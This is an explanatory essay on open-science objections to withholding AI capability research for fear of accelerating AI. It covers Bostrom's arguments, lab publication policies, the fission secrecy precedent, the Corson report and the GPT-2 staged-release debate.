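# Open-science objections to treating faster AI progress as a harm of publication

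## The argument that publishing can do harm by speeding up AI

Open science is the practice of publishing results, methods, data and code so that anyone can check and build on them. Machine learning researchers have long followed it, posting most of their findings online, often with the code. Over the past decade, some researchers and AI companies have defended an exception. They hold that publishing a finding can do harm simply by bringing powerful AI sooner, before anyone has learned to make it safe, and that its discoverers should therefore withhold it, delay it or disclose only part of it. Many university researchers and supporters of open-source software reject this exception. They think such restraint makes science harder to check, leaves knowledge with a few companies, and slows the safety research it is supposed to protect.

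### Misuse and acceleration

The more familiar worry about publication is misuse hazard, the risk that someone uses a published finding or model to do deliberate harm. For example, a paper explaining how to make a language model find security flaws in hospital software would help an attacker who read it. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, listed the detection of software flaws among such cases, along with fake video and personality analysis, and proposed that researchers assess this danger before they publish. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had already pointed to a precedent in computer security, where a researcher who discovers a flaw first tells the affected company, agrees with it on a period for repairs, and then publishes.

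Acceleration hazard is the risk that publishing a finding brings powerful AI sooner and so leaves less time to make it safe. For example, a published training method might halve the cost of every future model. A criminal could do nothing with it directly, but frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, could buy twice as much training for the same money. Each would then reach the next level of capability earlier than it otherwise would have. Any harm would come from competent people using the method as its inventors intended. The closest older idea is the "development hazard" in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's catalogue of dangerous information. *Types of information hazards* explains that progress in a field can raise technological or economic capabilities, with possibly bad consequences.

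The time gained from a method that halves the computing power needed for training depends on how fast methods are improving anyway. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older estimate, based on data from 2012 to 2023, that the computing power needed to bring a model to a given level in its main training phase fell about threefold a year. At that rate, a halving equals seven or eight months of ordinary progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a fall of about sixfold a year, which makes the halving worth four to five months. MIRI's own estimate, based on the models that reached each level of capability with the least computing power yet between 2023 and 2025, is a fall of 16 to 60 times a year, which makes the halving worth two or three months. All of these conversions assume that nobody else would have found the method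 soon, and they leave out growth in computing power, which would shorten the gain further.

Misuse and a general speed-up of AI are different hazards and need separate arguments. Secrecy about a software flaw can end once the company repairs it. A general speed-up has no equivalent repair, so it is much less clear when a delay in publishing should end. Much of the early writing on publication norms in AI also concerns misuse. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, for instance, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) weigh openness only against malicious use. A reader can accept what they say about holding back a hacking tool and still see no reason to hold back an efficient training method.

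### Three premises and a conclusion

The acceleration argument concerns capability findings, results that help build more able AI systems. It runs as follows.

1. Speed-up premise: publishing the finding makes powerful AI arrive sooner than it otherwise would.
2. Lost-time premise: earlier arrival leaves safety research and institutions less prepared.
3. Balance premise: the loss from earlier arrival outweighs the good that publication does.
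4. Conclusion: the discoverers should withhold or delay the finding.

People accept the speed-up premise because ideas are very easy to copy, so one lab's discovery can save every other lab the work of repeating it. The fullest early treatment is Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which he circulated as a technical report in 2016 and published in *Global Policy* the following year. He did not find the premise obvious, because if a law or norm forced every company to share, companies might earn less from their discoveries and spend less on research, and progress could slow. He thought a speed-up was plausible if a single developer chose to share more, especially theory and improvements in how systems are made, which is roughly the case of the cheaper training method.

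The lost-time premise rests on the belief that safety work needs calendar time and does not automatically keep pace with capability. Bostrom argued that extra openness across the field would help capability research more than safety research, because safety researchers already share most of their work. He added that institutions and international coordination also improve slowly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that much safety research consists of measuring how dangerous present systems are and forecasting the next ones, and that this work loses much of its value if the systems change faster than anyone can assess them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), on the use of AI to do AI research, notes that safety may be harder to speed up than capability because it is harder to measure.

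Two recent models express this premise mathematically. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a lab accumulates a stock of safety knowledge, *S*, which multiplies every later hazard (the rate at which catastrophe threatens in a given month) by *e*<sup>−*S*</sup>. A month of safety research at the usual share of the lab's computing power adds about 0.086 to *S*, which removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Twelve such months would remove about 64 percent. The 0.086 figure comes from fitting the model to an assumed outcome, not from measurement, and the fit uses judgments borrowed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

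*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a lab that, at full speed, puts half its computing power into capability and 5 percent into safety, with a dangerous period of 18 months. Safety research can continue during a pause in capability research. But hazard also accumulates each month, so delay lowers the total risk only if the growth of knowledge outweighs the longer exposure. Both models describe the pace of a whole development programme. A single paper would change that pace only slightly, and neither model estimates by how much.

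The balance premise appeals to people who think a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI would be permanent, while withholding a method would only delay its benefits. Bostrom showed how much this depends on whose interests count. Someone who gives equal weight to all future generations has much more reason to reduce the risk of extinction than to hurry. Someone who cares mostly about people alive now has more reason to hurry, because almost 1 percent of them die each year and advanced AI might save many of those lives. Faster AI might also avert other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, so Bostrom called the value of a speed-up uncertain even on the long-term view. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* also leaves open whether acceleration would be good overall.

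### Who has held the argument, and who has acted on it

Bostrom set out the considerations behind all three premises, but his main concern did not depend on them. He expected a little more openness to have only a modest influence on the speed of AI, and thought this effect was weaker than that of bringing competitors closer together. Suppose a control mechanism takes six months to build and test after the rest of a system works. A developer with a year's lead has time to do this. If everyone has the same algorithms, the careful developer loses the lead to someone less careful. This would be a problem even if openness did not change when powerful AI arrived, so it is a different argument from the acceleration argument, though the two are often made together. Bostrom also thought that nearly any increase in openness was desirable in the near term. He reasoned that if advanced AI was still far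 off, today's findings would have spread to everyone anyway before the critical stage, a defence of openness that weakens as that stage comes nearer.

People at OpenAI were discussing a similar concern weeks after its founding. In January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival lab DeepMind, wrote to Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger, and linked to a blog post on the subject. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, responded to the post in an email to Musk, writing that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI (2024) released the exchange during its legal dispute with Musk. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the longer text from the court record. In it, Sutskever's stated fear was that openness would let someone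 unscrupulous, with a great deal of hardware, build an unsafe AI that then improved very quickly, so he was concerned more with who would build it than with lost time. He also called sharing everything the right strategy in the short term, "for recruitment purposes".

In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI said it published most of its research at the time but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing safety research would matter more. Those concerns could be about misuse, acceleration or both. Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of development might become a race without time for precautions.

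By 2023 the practice had changed. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or training method, and cited "the competitive landscape" and safety as reasons. The accompanying system card, which described the model's risks, listed accelerated timelines as part of what OpenAI called "acceleration risk". Outsiders cannot tell how much of the secrecy each motive explains.

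Anthropic is the clearest example of a company acting on this argument. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), it wrote that it generally does not publish capabilities research "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It counted work that makes language models more efficient as capabilities research, which includes the training method in the example above. After training the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022, it used the model for safety research and did not release it until the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed. In the same document, Anthropic said that safety research needs frontier models and acknowledged the tension between building them and trying not to speed up AI progress.

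OpenAI's current position is less clear. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) made no commitment either way on publishing research and called the company's early nervousness about releasing GPT-2 misplaced. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) described the document as a turn towards wider rollout of AI. Altman still wrote that society needs time to adjust to each new level of capability, and proposed releasing models in steps. A person can therefore accept something close to the lost-time premise without concluding that researchers should withhold papers.

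### Four things that can be open

"Open" can refer to at least four things, and the acceleration argument does not bear on them equally:

- ideas and methods, such as the description of a new way to train a model;
- code, the programs that carry the method out;
- training data, the text, images or other material from which the model learns;
- weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model.

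A model has "open weights" if its developer releases the weights for download, with or without its data and training code. A company can publish the weights and keep the method secret, or do the reverse.

Hagendorff ranked such disclosures by availability, from a mere idea, through pseudocode and detailed papers, to trained models, source code and finished products. The scale suits misuse because each step up lowers the skill an attacker needs, so a researcher can reduce the danger by publishing the paper and withholding the code. Withholding the code does much less to limit acceleration. The organisations most able to bring powerful AI sooner are frontier labs, which have skilled engineers and huge amounts of computing power, and may need only a clear paragraph describing the cheaper training method.

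Weights are nearly the opposite case. They are the most useful thing an attacker without resources could get, but a lab already at the frontier may learn little from another company's slightly weaker model. Releasing weights probably affects pace mainly by helping followers catch up, since adapting a finished model costs far less than training it did, and this would add to the close competition that worried Bostrom. Data falls somewhere in between. Bostrom observed that once everyone has the same algorithms, computing power and data are the main advantages left, so a developer that releases its data gives up one of the two.

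Whittlestone and Ovadya pointed out that researchers can also vary when they release work and to whom. Most defenders of restraint exempt safety research, though this exemption depends on how clearly safety research can be distinguished from capability research. Bostrom considered openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it did not reveal too much else, and Anthropic publishes much of its safety research.

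### The objectors and their interests

The objectors include academics and company founders. Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* calls for open data and open models so that knowledge does not stay inside a few companies or countries. In *Marin*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Percy Liang (2026) presented a project that develops large models fully in the open. Andy Konwinski, who co-founded the software company Databricks and the search company Perplexity, complained in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) that universities have little access to the advanced systems that grew out of their own discoveries. According to Heath's *The fight to keep AI research in the open* (2026), Konwinski is spending $100 million of his own money on open research through the nonprofit Laude Institute. The institute gathered researchers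 and industry figures in San Francisco in July 2026, and Heath's *The AI frontier is closing* reports that the discussion kept returning to the concentration of talent, computing power and data in closed labs.

Most of these people have a stake in the debate. Liang is a Stanford professor and a co-founder of Together AI, which sells computing services for open models. Konwinski runs a venture capital firm, according to AI Spectrum India's *Databricks co-founder Andy Konwinski warns US is losing AI research edge*, and start-ups benefit when they don't have to rent a rival's technology. Academics build careers on publications. The labs have at least as much at stake, since a secret method is worth money whether or not it is dangerous, and Whittlestone and Ovadya warned early on that a lab could use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to itself. The computer scientist Yoav Artzi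 (2026) wrote in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides has largely taken over the debate about open weights. These interests are a good reason to distrust anyone's account of their own motives, but they don't affect whether the premises are true.

The objectors also dispute different parts of the argument, and some of their complaints conflict. Semafor's *Laude Institute ramps efforts to bring more AI research to light* (2025) reported that technology companies publish less than they did before the AI race heated up, and said this may slow AI progress. For someone who accepts the acceleration argument, that slowdown is the purpose of restraint. An objector who makes this complaint has granted most of the premise that publishing speeds up AI, and has to dispute one of the other premises instead. The table sorts the main objections by the part of the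 argument they dispute.

| Objection | Part of the argument in dispute |
|---|---|
| Science works because researchers share what they know | Balance premise |
| The argument covers almost all machine-learning research | Step from the premises to the conclusion |
| Outsiders cannot check withheld results | Balance premise |
| Restraint concentrates knowledge in a few firms | Balance premise |
| Safety research depends on published methods | Lost-time premise, and also the balance premise |
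| Others will soon find or copy the result anyway | Speed-up premise |
| No lab has the authority to slow AI on everyone's behalf | Step from the premises to the conclusion |

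## Shared knowledge as a norm of science

The oldest objection to withholding results is that it breaks a rule on which science depends. Researchers build on one another's published work and are expected to publish their own in return. A lab that reads everyone else's papers but keeps its own best results secret uses shared knowledge without adding to it. If enough labs do this, that knowledge stops growing and everyone's work suffers, including theirs. The objection applies even when the motive is good, because other researchers can't build on a withheld finding, whether it was withheld to protect humanity or for profit.

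### Why scientists share

The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the best-known statement of the norm of shared knowledge in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), which sets out four norms to which scientists hold one another. They judge a claim by the evidence, whoever makes it ("universalism"). They answer to fellow experts, which leaves little room for self-serving claims ("disinterestedness"). They suspend judgment until they have examined the evidence ("organized skepticism"). The fourth norm, "communism", is common ownership of findings. Boyle's law carries Boyle's name, but neither Boyle nor his heirs had any say in who could use it. Discoverers get recognition, and since recognition depends on publication, ambition usually leads scientists to share their findings, as the norm requires.

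Merton called secrecy the antithesis of this norm. His example was Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist who kept important discoveries to himself, perhaps out of modesty. The novelist Aldous Huxley admired Cavendish's genius but thought him selfish. Merton took this as a sign that people condemn suppressing a discovery even when nobody profits from the secrecy. This is a difficulty for the acceleration argument, because its defenders also say that their motives are unselfish.

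But Merton was describing what scientists believed. He inferred the norms from scientists' habits, their writings and their indignation when someone broke the rules, and this evidence cannot show that the scientists were right. He thought the norms were binding both because they worked and because scientists believed them "right and good".

In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962), a chemist turned philosopher, explained why sharing works by imagining many helpers who must finish a huge jigsaw puzzle as quickly as possible. If each helper works alone on an equal share of the pieces, hardly any will fit together. If each gets a full copy of the puzzle, the group will do little better than its best member would have done alone. The work goes quickly only if the helpers can all see the same puzzle, because each piece placed shows the others what to try next. Scientists coordinate in this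 way by reading one another's results and choosing their next problem accordingly. Polanyi thought that cutting them off from one another would stop progress, since each would run out of the good problems that present knowledge suggests. He expected nearly the same result if a central authority tried to direct them.

Frontier labs that work in secret on the same problems somewhat resemble Polanyi's helpers with duplicate puzzles. The comparison is imperfect because each lab employs many researchers who see one another's work, and Polanyi explicitly excluded industrial and government laboratories from his account.

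### How machine learning adopted the norm

Machine learning researchers chose this norm deliberately and twice organised to defend it. In 2000 Leslie Kaelbling, a professor at MIT, founded the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), which was free to read online. The leading journal at the time was *Machine Learning*, owned by the Dutch publisher Kluwer. It cost institutions $1,050 a year, and authors could wait up to a year for an article to appear in print, according to a *Boston Globe* report that JMLR reproduces in its history. JMLR promised reviews within six weeks and put accepted papers online at once.

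In October 2001, forty members of *Machine Learning*'s editorial board announced that they had resigned and endorsed a new journal, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR). They argued in *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR* (Jordan, 2001) that authors earned nothing from subscriptions and wanted their papers to reach readers quickly and widely, while the fees shut out a potentially much larger community of researchers worldwide. Kluwer (2001), which published *Machine Learning*, replied that it would continue to support the journal and called its prestige unequalled. JMLR nevertheless ranked first among artificial intelligence journals in a citation listing for 2002.

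The second dispute began when the publisher Springer Nature announced *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a subscription journal. Researchers could already post preprints, papers made public before peer review, on servers such as arXiv. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University who had signed the 2001 letter, coordinated a pledge not to write, review or edit for the new journal. Retraction Watch's *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (2018) reported 2,160 signatures within three days. infoDOCKET's *Why Are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal and Shunning Others* (2018) noted that the signatories also rejected journals that charge authors instead of readers. The publisher replied that it encouraged preprints and the sharing of data and code, but that a selective journal is expensive to run and it thought spreading the cost among many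 readers was fairest.

Both disputes were about the price of reading papers that their authors had already decided to publish. Neither pledge commits anyone to publishing everything. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell all signed the 2001 letter and later, without contradiction, became some of the best-known people warning about advanced AI. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article wrote that some of the protesters were on leave at Amazon or Google, where their work could disappear from public view altogether, and that this seemed to trouble people less than subscription fees did.

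The organisers valued sharing in large part because it made the field move faster, which the acceleration argument counts as the harm. Dietterich told Retraction Watch that open access speeds up scientific progress because anyone on earth can read the latest research and contribute to it. Kaelbling's supporters made the same case in 2001, and the *Globe* illustrated it with a statistician in Mongolia who might spur the next breakthrough.

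### Sharing as a duty

An objector can defend the norm by arguing that researchers owe one another their findings, and that good consequences elsewhere cannot easily override that duty. An objector can also argue that a general rule of publishing has better results than the alternatives. These two defenses lead to quite different arguments with someone who fears faster AI progress.

The case for a duty is strongest when it rests on fairness. The cheaper training method in the earlier example would combine one lab's idea with decades of published work by other people. Merton quoted the French scientist Réaumur, who was criticized for giving away secrets when he published methods of making steel. Réaumur asked whether our discoveries are so much our own that the public has no right to them. If the public does have such a right, the balance premise is irrelevant. A lab could not withhold a discovery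 merely because withholding it would do more good.

Very few people hold the duty in so strict a form, though, because it would require a researcher to publish working instructions for attacking a hospital's software. Anyone who accepts an exception for misuse hazard has to explain why there should not also be one for acceleration hazard. They can reasonably answer that an attack on a hospital is a near and specific harm, while the harm from a general speed-up is remote and depends on a chain of guesses. But this answer would lose its force if the evidence for the second harm improved, so it cannot make the duty independent of consequences.

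The duty to share findings also rules out commercial secrecy, which many of its defenders would rather not condemn. Merton saw that common ownership of findings was incompatible with treating technology as private property, and he thought suppressing inventions went against the whole rationale of science. By that standard, a company that hides a method to make money breaks the norm as much as one that hides it for fear of speeding up AI progress. An objector who accepts ordinary trade secrets therefore needs a further reason to object to withholding research because of that fear.

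Philosophers have also questioned whether freedom in science can override other values. In *Constraints on Free Inquiry*, a chapter of a 2001 book, Kitcher considered research into supposed natural differences between races or sexes. He imagined a society where many people privately believe that a disadvantaged group is unsuited to some role. Evidence that seems to support the belief would hurt the group, while evidence against it would change little. He also assumed that the evidence would probably be inconclusive, and that most people would treat a fifty-fifty result as near proof of what they already think. Under these conditions, the research would bring the group a serious risk of harm and no prospect of benefit, and Kitcher concluded that scientists ought not to do it. He answered the objection that scientists have a duty to seek the truth by arguing that the duty to protect people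 who are already badly off is much less controversial, and that one has to weigh the two duties against each other.

Neither a duty to pursue knowledge nor a duty to share it settles the matter by itself. Kitcher's argument offers little further support for restraint, because it depends on features that a capability finding lacks. In his example, weak evidence harms people because others overrate it, whereas a cheaper training method would cause harm because it works. He was also asking whether to do the research at all, not whether to publish it.

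Critics have also disputed the argument in its original context. *Contemporary Nativism, Scientific Texture, and the Moral Limits of Free Inquiry (2022)* finds some of its key premises unconvincing. *Two Millian Arguments* counters it with the philosopher Helen Longino's view that free criticism lets a community overcome its biases. Such criticism might correct a false belief about race or sex, but if applied to a training method, it would probably improve the method.

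Kitcher opposed an official ban even on research he thought was wrong to pursue, since people would assume the authorities were hiding an unwelcome truth. He also expected little from self-restraint, because researchers drawn to a subject will find reasons why the argument against it does not apply to them. In AI, that warning applies to both academics and companies, since both have a stake in the conclusion.

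### Sharing as a rule justified by its results

The other defence accepts that consequences matter but denies that researchers should calculate them paper by paper, because they are poor judges of where a finding will lead. Polanyi recalled that on a BBC programme in January 1945, someone asked him and the philosopher Bertrand Russell what technical uses the theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, though Einstein had published the theory forty years earlier and the first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. If experts predict this badly, publishing as a rule may well have better results than guessing at the consequences of each paper. Exceptions might also spread, since a lab allowed to withhold one dangerous paper will soon find others that look dangerous.

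Kitcher replied that people can keep their promises in general and still break one when keeping it would clearly do harm, and that scientists could likewise keep inquiry free except in clear cases. He would give free inquiry the benefit of any doubt, which should stop the exceptions from spreading. His rule permits restraint in principle, but withholding a single paper is hard to justify under it, because the paper's effect on when powerful AI arrives is so hard to estimate. Economic studies of secrecy may narrow the doubt, but until that happens, the rule mostly favours publication.

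By Polanyi's count, a dozen or more major discoveries had to follow relativity before it could contribute to a bomb, whereas a method that halves the cost of training has an obvious use from the start. The difficulty of predicting how findings will be used is therefore a good reason to publish theory but a weaker reason to publish improvements in production.

A bigger problem for this defence is that the benefit its supporters most often cite is faster progress. Polanyi supposed, for the sake of his example, that the helpers' puzzle was urgent, and Dietterich wanted to lower the barriers to research progress. Someone who fears that powerful AI will come too soon can agree with both of them about how science works and still conclude that researchers should stop sharing their findings. So the appeal to speed cannot by itself justify publishing capability findings.

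The objector can still point to other benefits of sharing, such as the chance for outsiders to check results. Polanyi also suggests a better reply. He allowed that society might come to abhor some branch of science and stop it, but he wrote that one can only "kill or mutilate the advance of science", not shape it, because it advances by unpredictable steps. Defenders of restraint want to slow capability research while safety research carries on. If Polanyi was right, they may end up slowing both, and the lost-time premise gives them no reason to want that. However, his claim was sweeping, and his evidence came mainly from failed attempts in the 1940s to plan British university science by choosing which subjects to develop, which is harder than holding back a particular result.

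### The physicists who withheld fission results

When Merton wrote in 1942 that secrecy was the antithesis of science, American physicists had been keeping papers on nuclear fission out of their journals for about two years. They did so to slow down a rival, which makes this the closest precedent for the argument that publication does harm by speeding up AI progress.

Chemists in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, at the end of 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then at Columbia University, realised that a bomb might be possible if each split released enough neutrons to split further atoms. He feared that Nazi Germany would build one first, and early in 1939 he began asking colleagues in America and Europe to withhold their measurements. Enrico Fermi, also at Columbia, disliked the idea but complied. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot's team answered that the proposal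 was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already heard about related work. The Columbia and Paris groups both published in April. By the end of the month, German scientists who had read the Paris results had written to their country's military about nuclear explosives.

The next attempt to withhold fission research was more successful. In 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee to which American journal editors sent papers on fission, and authors agreed to hold back the sensitive ones. Louis Turner of Princeton withheld a paper on how the common form of uranium might yield a new source of nuclear energy, and the *Physical Review* did not print it until 1946. Some sensitive work was still published. In June 1940 the same journal reported the discovery of neptunium, a step towards plutonium, and British physicists protested.

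The best evidence that secrecy hindered the German nuclear project concerns graphite, a cheap material that can slow neutrons enough to keep a reactor going. Fermi's group at Columbia measured how few neutrons graphite absorbs, and Szilard persuaded them not to publish the figure. In Germany, Walther Bothe made a similar measurement early in 1941, probably with impure graphite, and concluded that it absorbed too many. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was very scarce. By withholding their figure, which might have exposed Bothe's mistake, the Columbia physicists denied a rival the correction that open publication normally provides. Historians disagree about how much the mistake mattered, since the German project also had far less money and political backing than the American one. Secrecy could also reveal information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed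 that Western journals had stopped carrying fission papers, guessed the reason, and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

A defender of restraint can fairly conclude from this history that scientists can suspend the norm for a particular subject without government orders, and that doing so may slow a competitor. The 1939 attempt also shows how easily such an agreement fails when one capable group does not join.

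The history is much less informative about whether secrecy can gain time for safety. Szilard wanted to slow Germany's work while his own side moved quickly. American physicists went on sharing results privately, and their secrecy ended in a crash programme to build the bomb. They never tried to delay the bomb for everyone, including themselves, which is the kind of delay the acceleration argument calls for. Similarly, a frontier lab that withholds a training method but uses it on its own models may hold back its rivals while advancing the frontier itself. The physicists were also largely worried about misuse, specifically what a particular government would do with the weapon.

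### Openness as a way to stay ahead

Forty years later the United States faced a similar choice about the Soviet Union, and its scientific establishment mostly favored openness. Officials believed that the Soviet military was relying on American research. In August 1982, days before an optics conference in San Diego, the Defense Department warned speakers that their talks might break export rules or the terms of their contracts, and the speakers withdrew more than 150 of 626 papers. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), usually called the Corson report after the panel's chairman, Dale Corson, describes the incident and examines whether the benefits of such controls outweighed the harms.

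The National Academies panel agreed that the Soviet Union was acquiring a good deal of important technology. But in the cases it examined closely, it saw no documented example of open scientific communication directly causing a loss critical to national security. Equipment sales, espionage and illegal trade did more damage. Secrecy would also slow American research, because scientists would learn less from one another, miss more errors and avoid restricted fields. American researchers had freely shared information about the transistor in the early 1950s, and the panel credited this with greatly stimulating the country's electronics and computer industries. It recommended "security by accomplishment", which meant staying ahead by moving faster. The Harvard Crimson's *Behind Closed Doors* (1982) quoted the panel's view that the risk of openness was acceptable because American institutions could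 develop new technology quickly enough to keep their advantage.

This is a strong reply to the fission precedent but a poor one to the acceleration argument, because the panel wanted to preserve a lead, and a country can do that while everyone speeds up. Someone who thinks the whole field is moving too fast would see security by accomplishment as a description of the problem. The report helps the objector only if what matters is who builds powerful AI first. In that case, openness might keep a careful country ahead, but the panel was comparing two rivals, one clearly stronger in science, and competition between AI labs can be much closer.

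The panel's conditions for restriction are more useful than its slogan. According to the National Academies summary, universities should face no limits on communication unless a technology met all four of these tests:

- it is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short;
- it has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques;
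- its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term;
- the United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

A much cheaper way to train AI models would pass the first test easily, and probably the second, since training is how companies produce a model. Applying the third test to acceleration hazard would mean replacing the Soviet military benefit with a significant speed-up at other frontier labs. The fourth would often be the hardest to pass, because several labs may be close to the same discovery. If a technology met all four tests but did not warrant classification, the panel accepted no limit on publication stronger than a review. The university would send the manuscript to the funding agency and the publisher at the same time, and the agency would have 60 days to ask for changes, but the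 university would keep the right to publish.

The panel also distinguished published science from know-how, which worried it much more. Know-how is the practical skill of making something work, and people mostly learn it by working alongside those who have it. The line is less clear in machine learning, because a paper with code can convey much of the know-how. A lab could still follow the distinction by publishing the idea behind a method and keeping the details of large training runs private. That would preserve some shared knowledge, although, like withholding code, it might do little to slow another frontier lab.

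The White House (1985) adopted much of this reasoning three years later in National Security Decision Directive 189, which cited the Corson study and declared that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security required control, agencies were to classify the research. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that the directive and its covering memorandum contained a loophole. FAS's *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research* reports that the Defense Department reaffirmed the policy in 2008, after complaints that restrictions had multiplied since the September 2001 attacks.

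NSDD-189 is good evidence that a government with a serious rival can decide that open research is worth the risk. But the directive applies to federally funded research at universities, colleges and laboratories, and it restrains officials who might want to silence scientists. A company that withholds a method it developed with its own money does not violate it.

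## Why the argument reaches almost all machine-learning research

Concerns about misuse apply only to particular findings. Most machine-learning papers wouldn't help a criminal, so a rule against publishing dangerous tools would leave the field largely as it is. Acceleration hazard applies much more widely, because machine-learning researchers mostly try to make AI systems work better, and a paper that succeeds brings powerful AI a little closer. If that counts as a harm of publication, then achieving the field's ordinary aim does harm, and the argument seems to imply that nearly everyone in the field should stop publishing. Objectors think an argument with that conclusion must contain a mistake.

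Shevlane's Oxford dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with people in AI research. It describes a typical project in which researchers change part of how they build or train a model, measure the result on standard tests, and compare it with similar models. Shevlane writes that the field is guided by the question "How can we build better AI systems?"

A defender of restraint can answer that a small speed-up does little harm. If the computing power needed for training falls about sixfold a year, a method that saves 1 percent of it speeds progress up by only about two days. But the balance premise compares the harm of publishing with the good, and a 1 percent saving does little good either. If the two shrink together, the verdict is the same for small and large papers. The most promising alternative justification for exempting small papers is that some burdens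 of restraint don't shrink with the finding. Someone has to review each paper, and its authors lose credit, whether the method speeds progress up by two days or four months.

### Four hard cases

An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. A faster one reaches the same quality with less computing power, and every lab can use it, so it is the clearest target for the acceleration argument. It also lets a university group or a safety team train more models on a small budget. Its inventors may have tested it only on small models, and if so they won't know whether it saves computing power on the largest ones.

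A public benchmark, a set of test problems on which anyone can score a model, speeds up research by showing developers which of their changes help, even though it doesn't improve any model by itself. Benchmarks also help people measure danger, though less reliably than their names suggest. *Safetywashing* (2024) warns that a test presented as a measure of safety may largely track general ability, and recommends that designers of safety tests report how closely scores correlate with that ability. When the correlation is high, developers can use the test as another target for improving capability.

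A chip layout that cut the cost of computation by a tenth would help a frontier lab about as much as a training method that needed a tenth less computation, and more than most machine-learning papers do. But chip design isn't machine-learning research, and the engineers may have designed the layout with video games in mind. If the acceleration argument applies to their work, it also applies to much of electrical engineering.

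Even a paper reporting that a promising method failed speeds up the field, because other teams can skip the experiment and use their computing power for something better. German physicists lost time during the Second World War because nobody corrected Bothe's measurement of graphite, and withholding a failed result could delay AI researchers in the same way. Applied consistently, the acceleration argument would support letting researchers, including safety researchers, repeat one another's mistakes.

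A defender could accept the conclusion for the optimiser and dismiss the other three as too small or too indirect, but would need to estimate each paper's effect to do so. The kind of paper is a poor guide, because the chip layout might matter more than the optimiser.

### The dispute over GPT-2

The 2019 dispute over OpenAI's language model GPT-2 concerned misuse, so it helps test which familiar arguments for openness also answer a worry about speed. The model had 1.5 billion parameters (weights), and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given a few lines, it could continue with several paragraphs of coherent prose. With *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019), OpenAI released a technical paper and a much smaller model. It withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset because it feared people would use them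 for fake news, impersonation and spam. It also admitted that nobody could control this kind of research "without slowing down the progress of AI as a whole".

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the "staged release" that followed. OpenAI first released a model with 124 million parameters, then one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. During those nine months, it monitored online forums and arranged for four outside research groups to study the models. It saw people discussing misuse but found minimal evidence of actual misuse.

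Staff at OpenAI also wanted to set a precedent. One told Shevlane that researchers needed to start changing their publication norms while the idea still seemed like "a big joke", or they would not be ready in five years, when it would be very important.

Many researchers were unimpressed by OpenAI's decision to withhold the model. Anima Anandkumar, director of machine-learning research at Nvidia, debated it with OpenAI's Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage on a live panel, which the podcast TWIML published as *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model* (2019). According to VentureBeat, Anandkumar argued that withholding the model hurt students and academics with the fewest resources, and would do little to stop malicious people, who could reproduce it from ideas that were already public.

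The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton accepted that fabricated text posed some risk to society, but questioned what OpenAI would gain by withholding the model. In *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*, he called the work "straight down the middle" of mainstream research and said he would expect a similar step from any of tens of equally strong labs within a month or two.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, complained that OpenAI had shown the full model to journalists but not to academics, and had published a list of risks without a rigorous assessment. It also rejected OpenAI's comparison with the "responsible disclosure" of software flaws, because OpenAI had no company to warn and had set no date for release.

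Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, made the fullest case for release in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He argued that technologies used to deceive lose most of their power once people know about them, as happened with Photoshop. He also credited the field's rapid progress to open code, which lets researchers check claims and build on one another's work without starting again.

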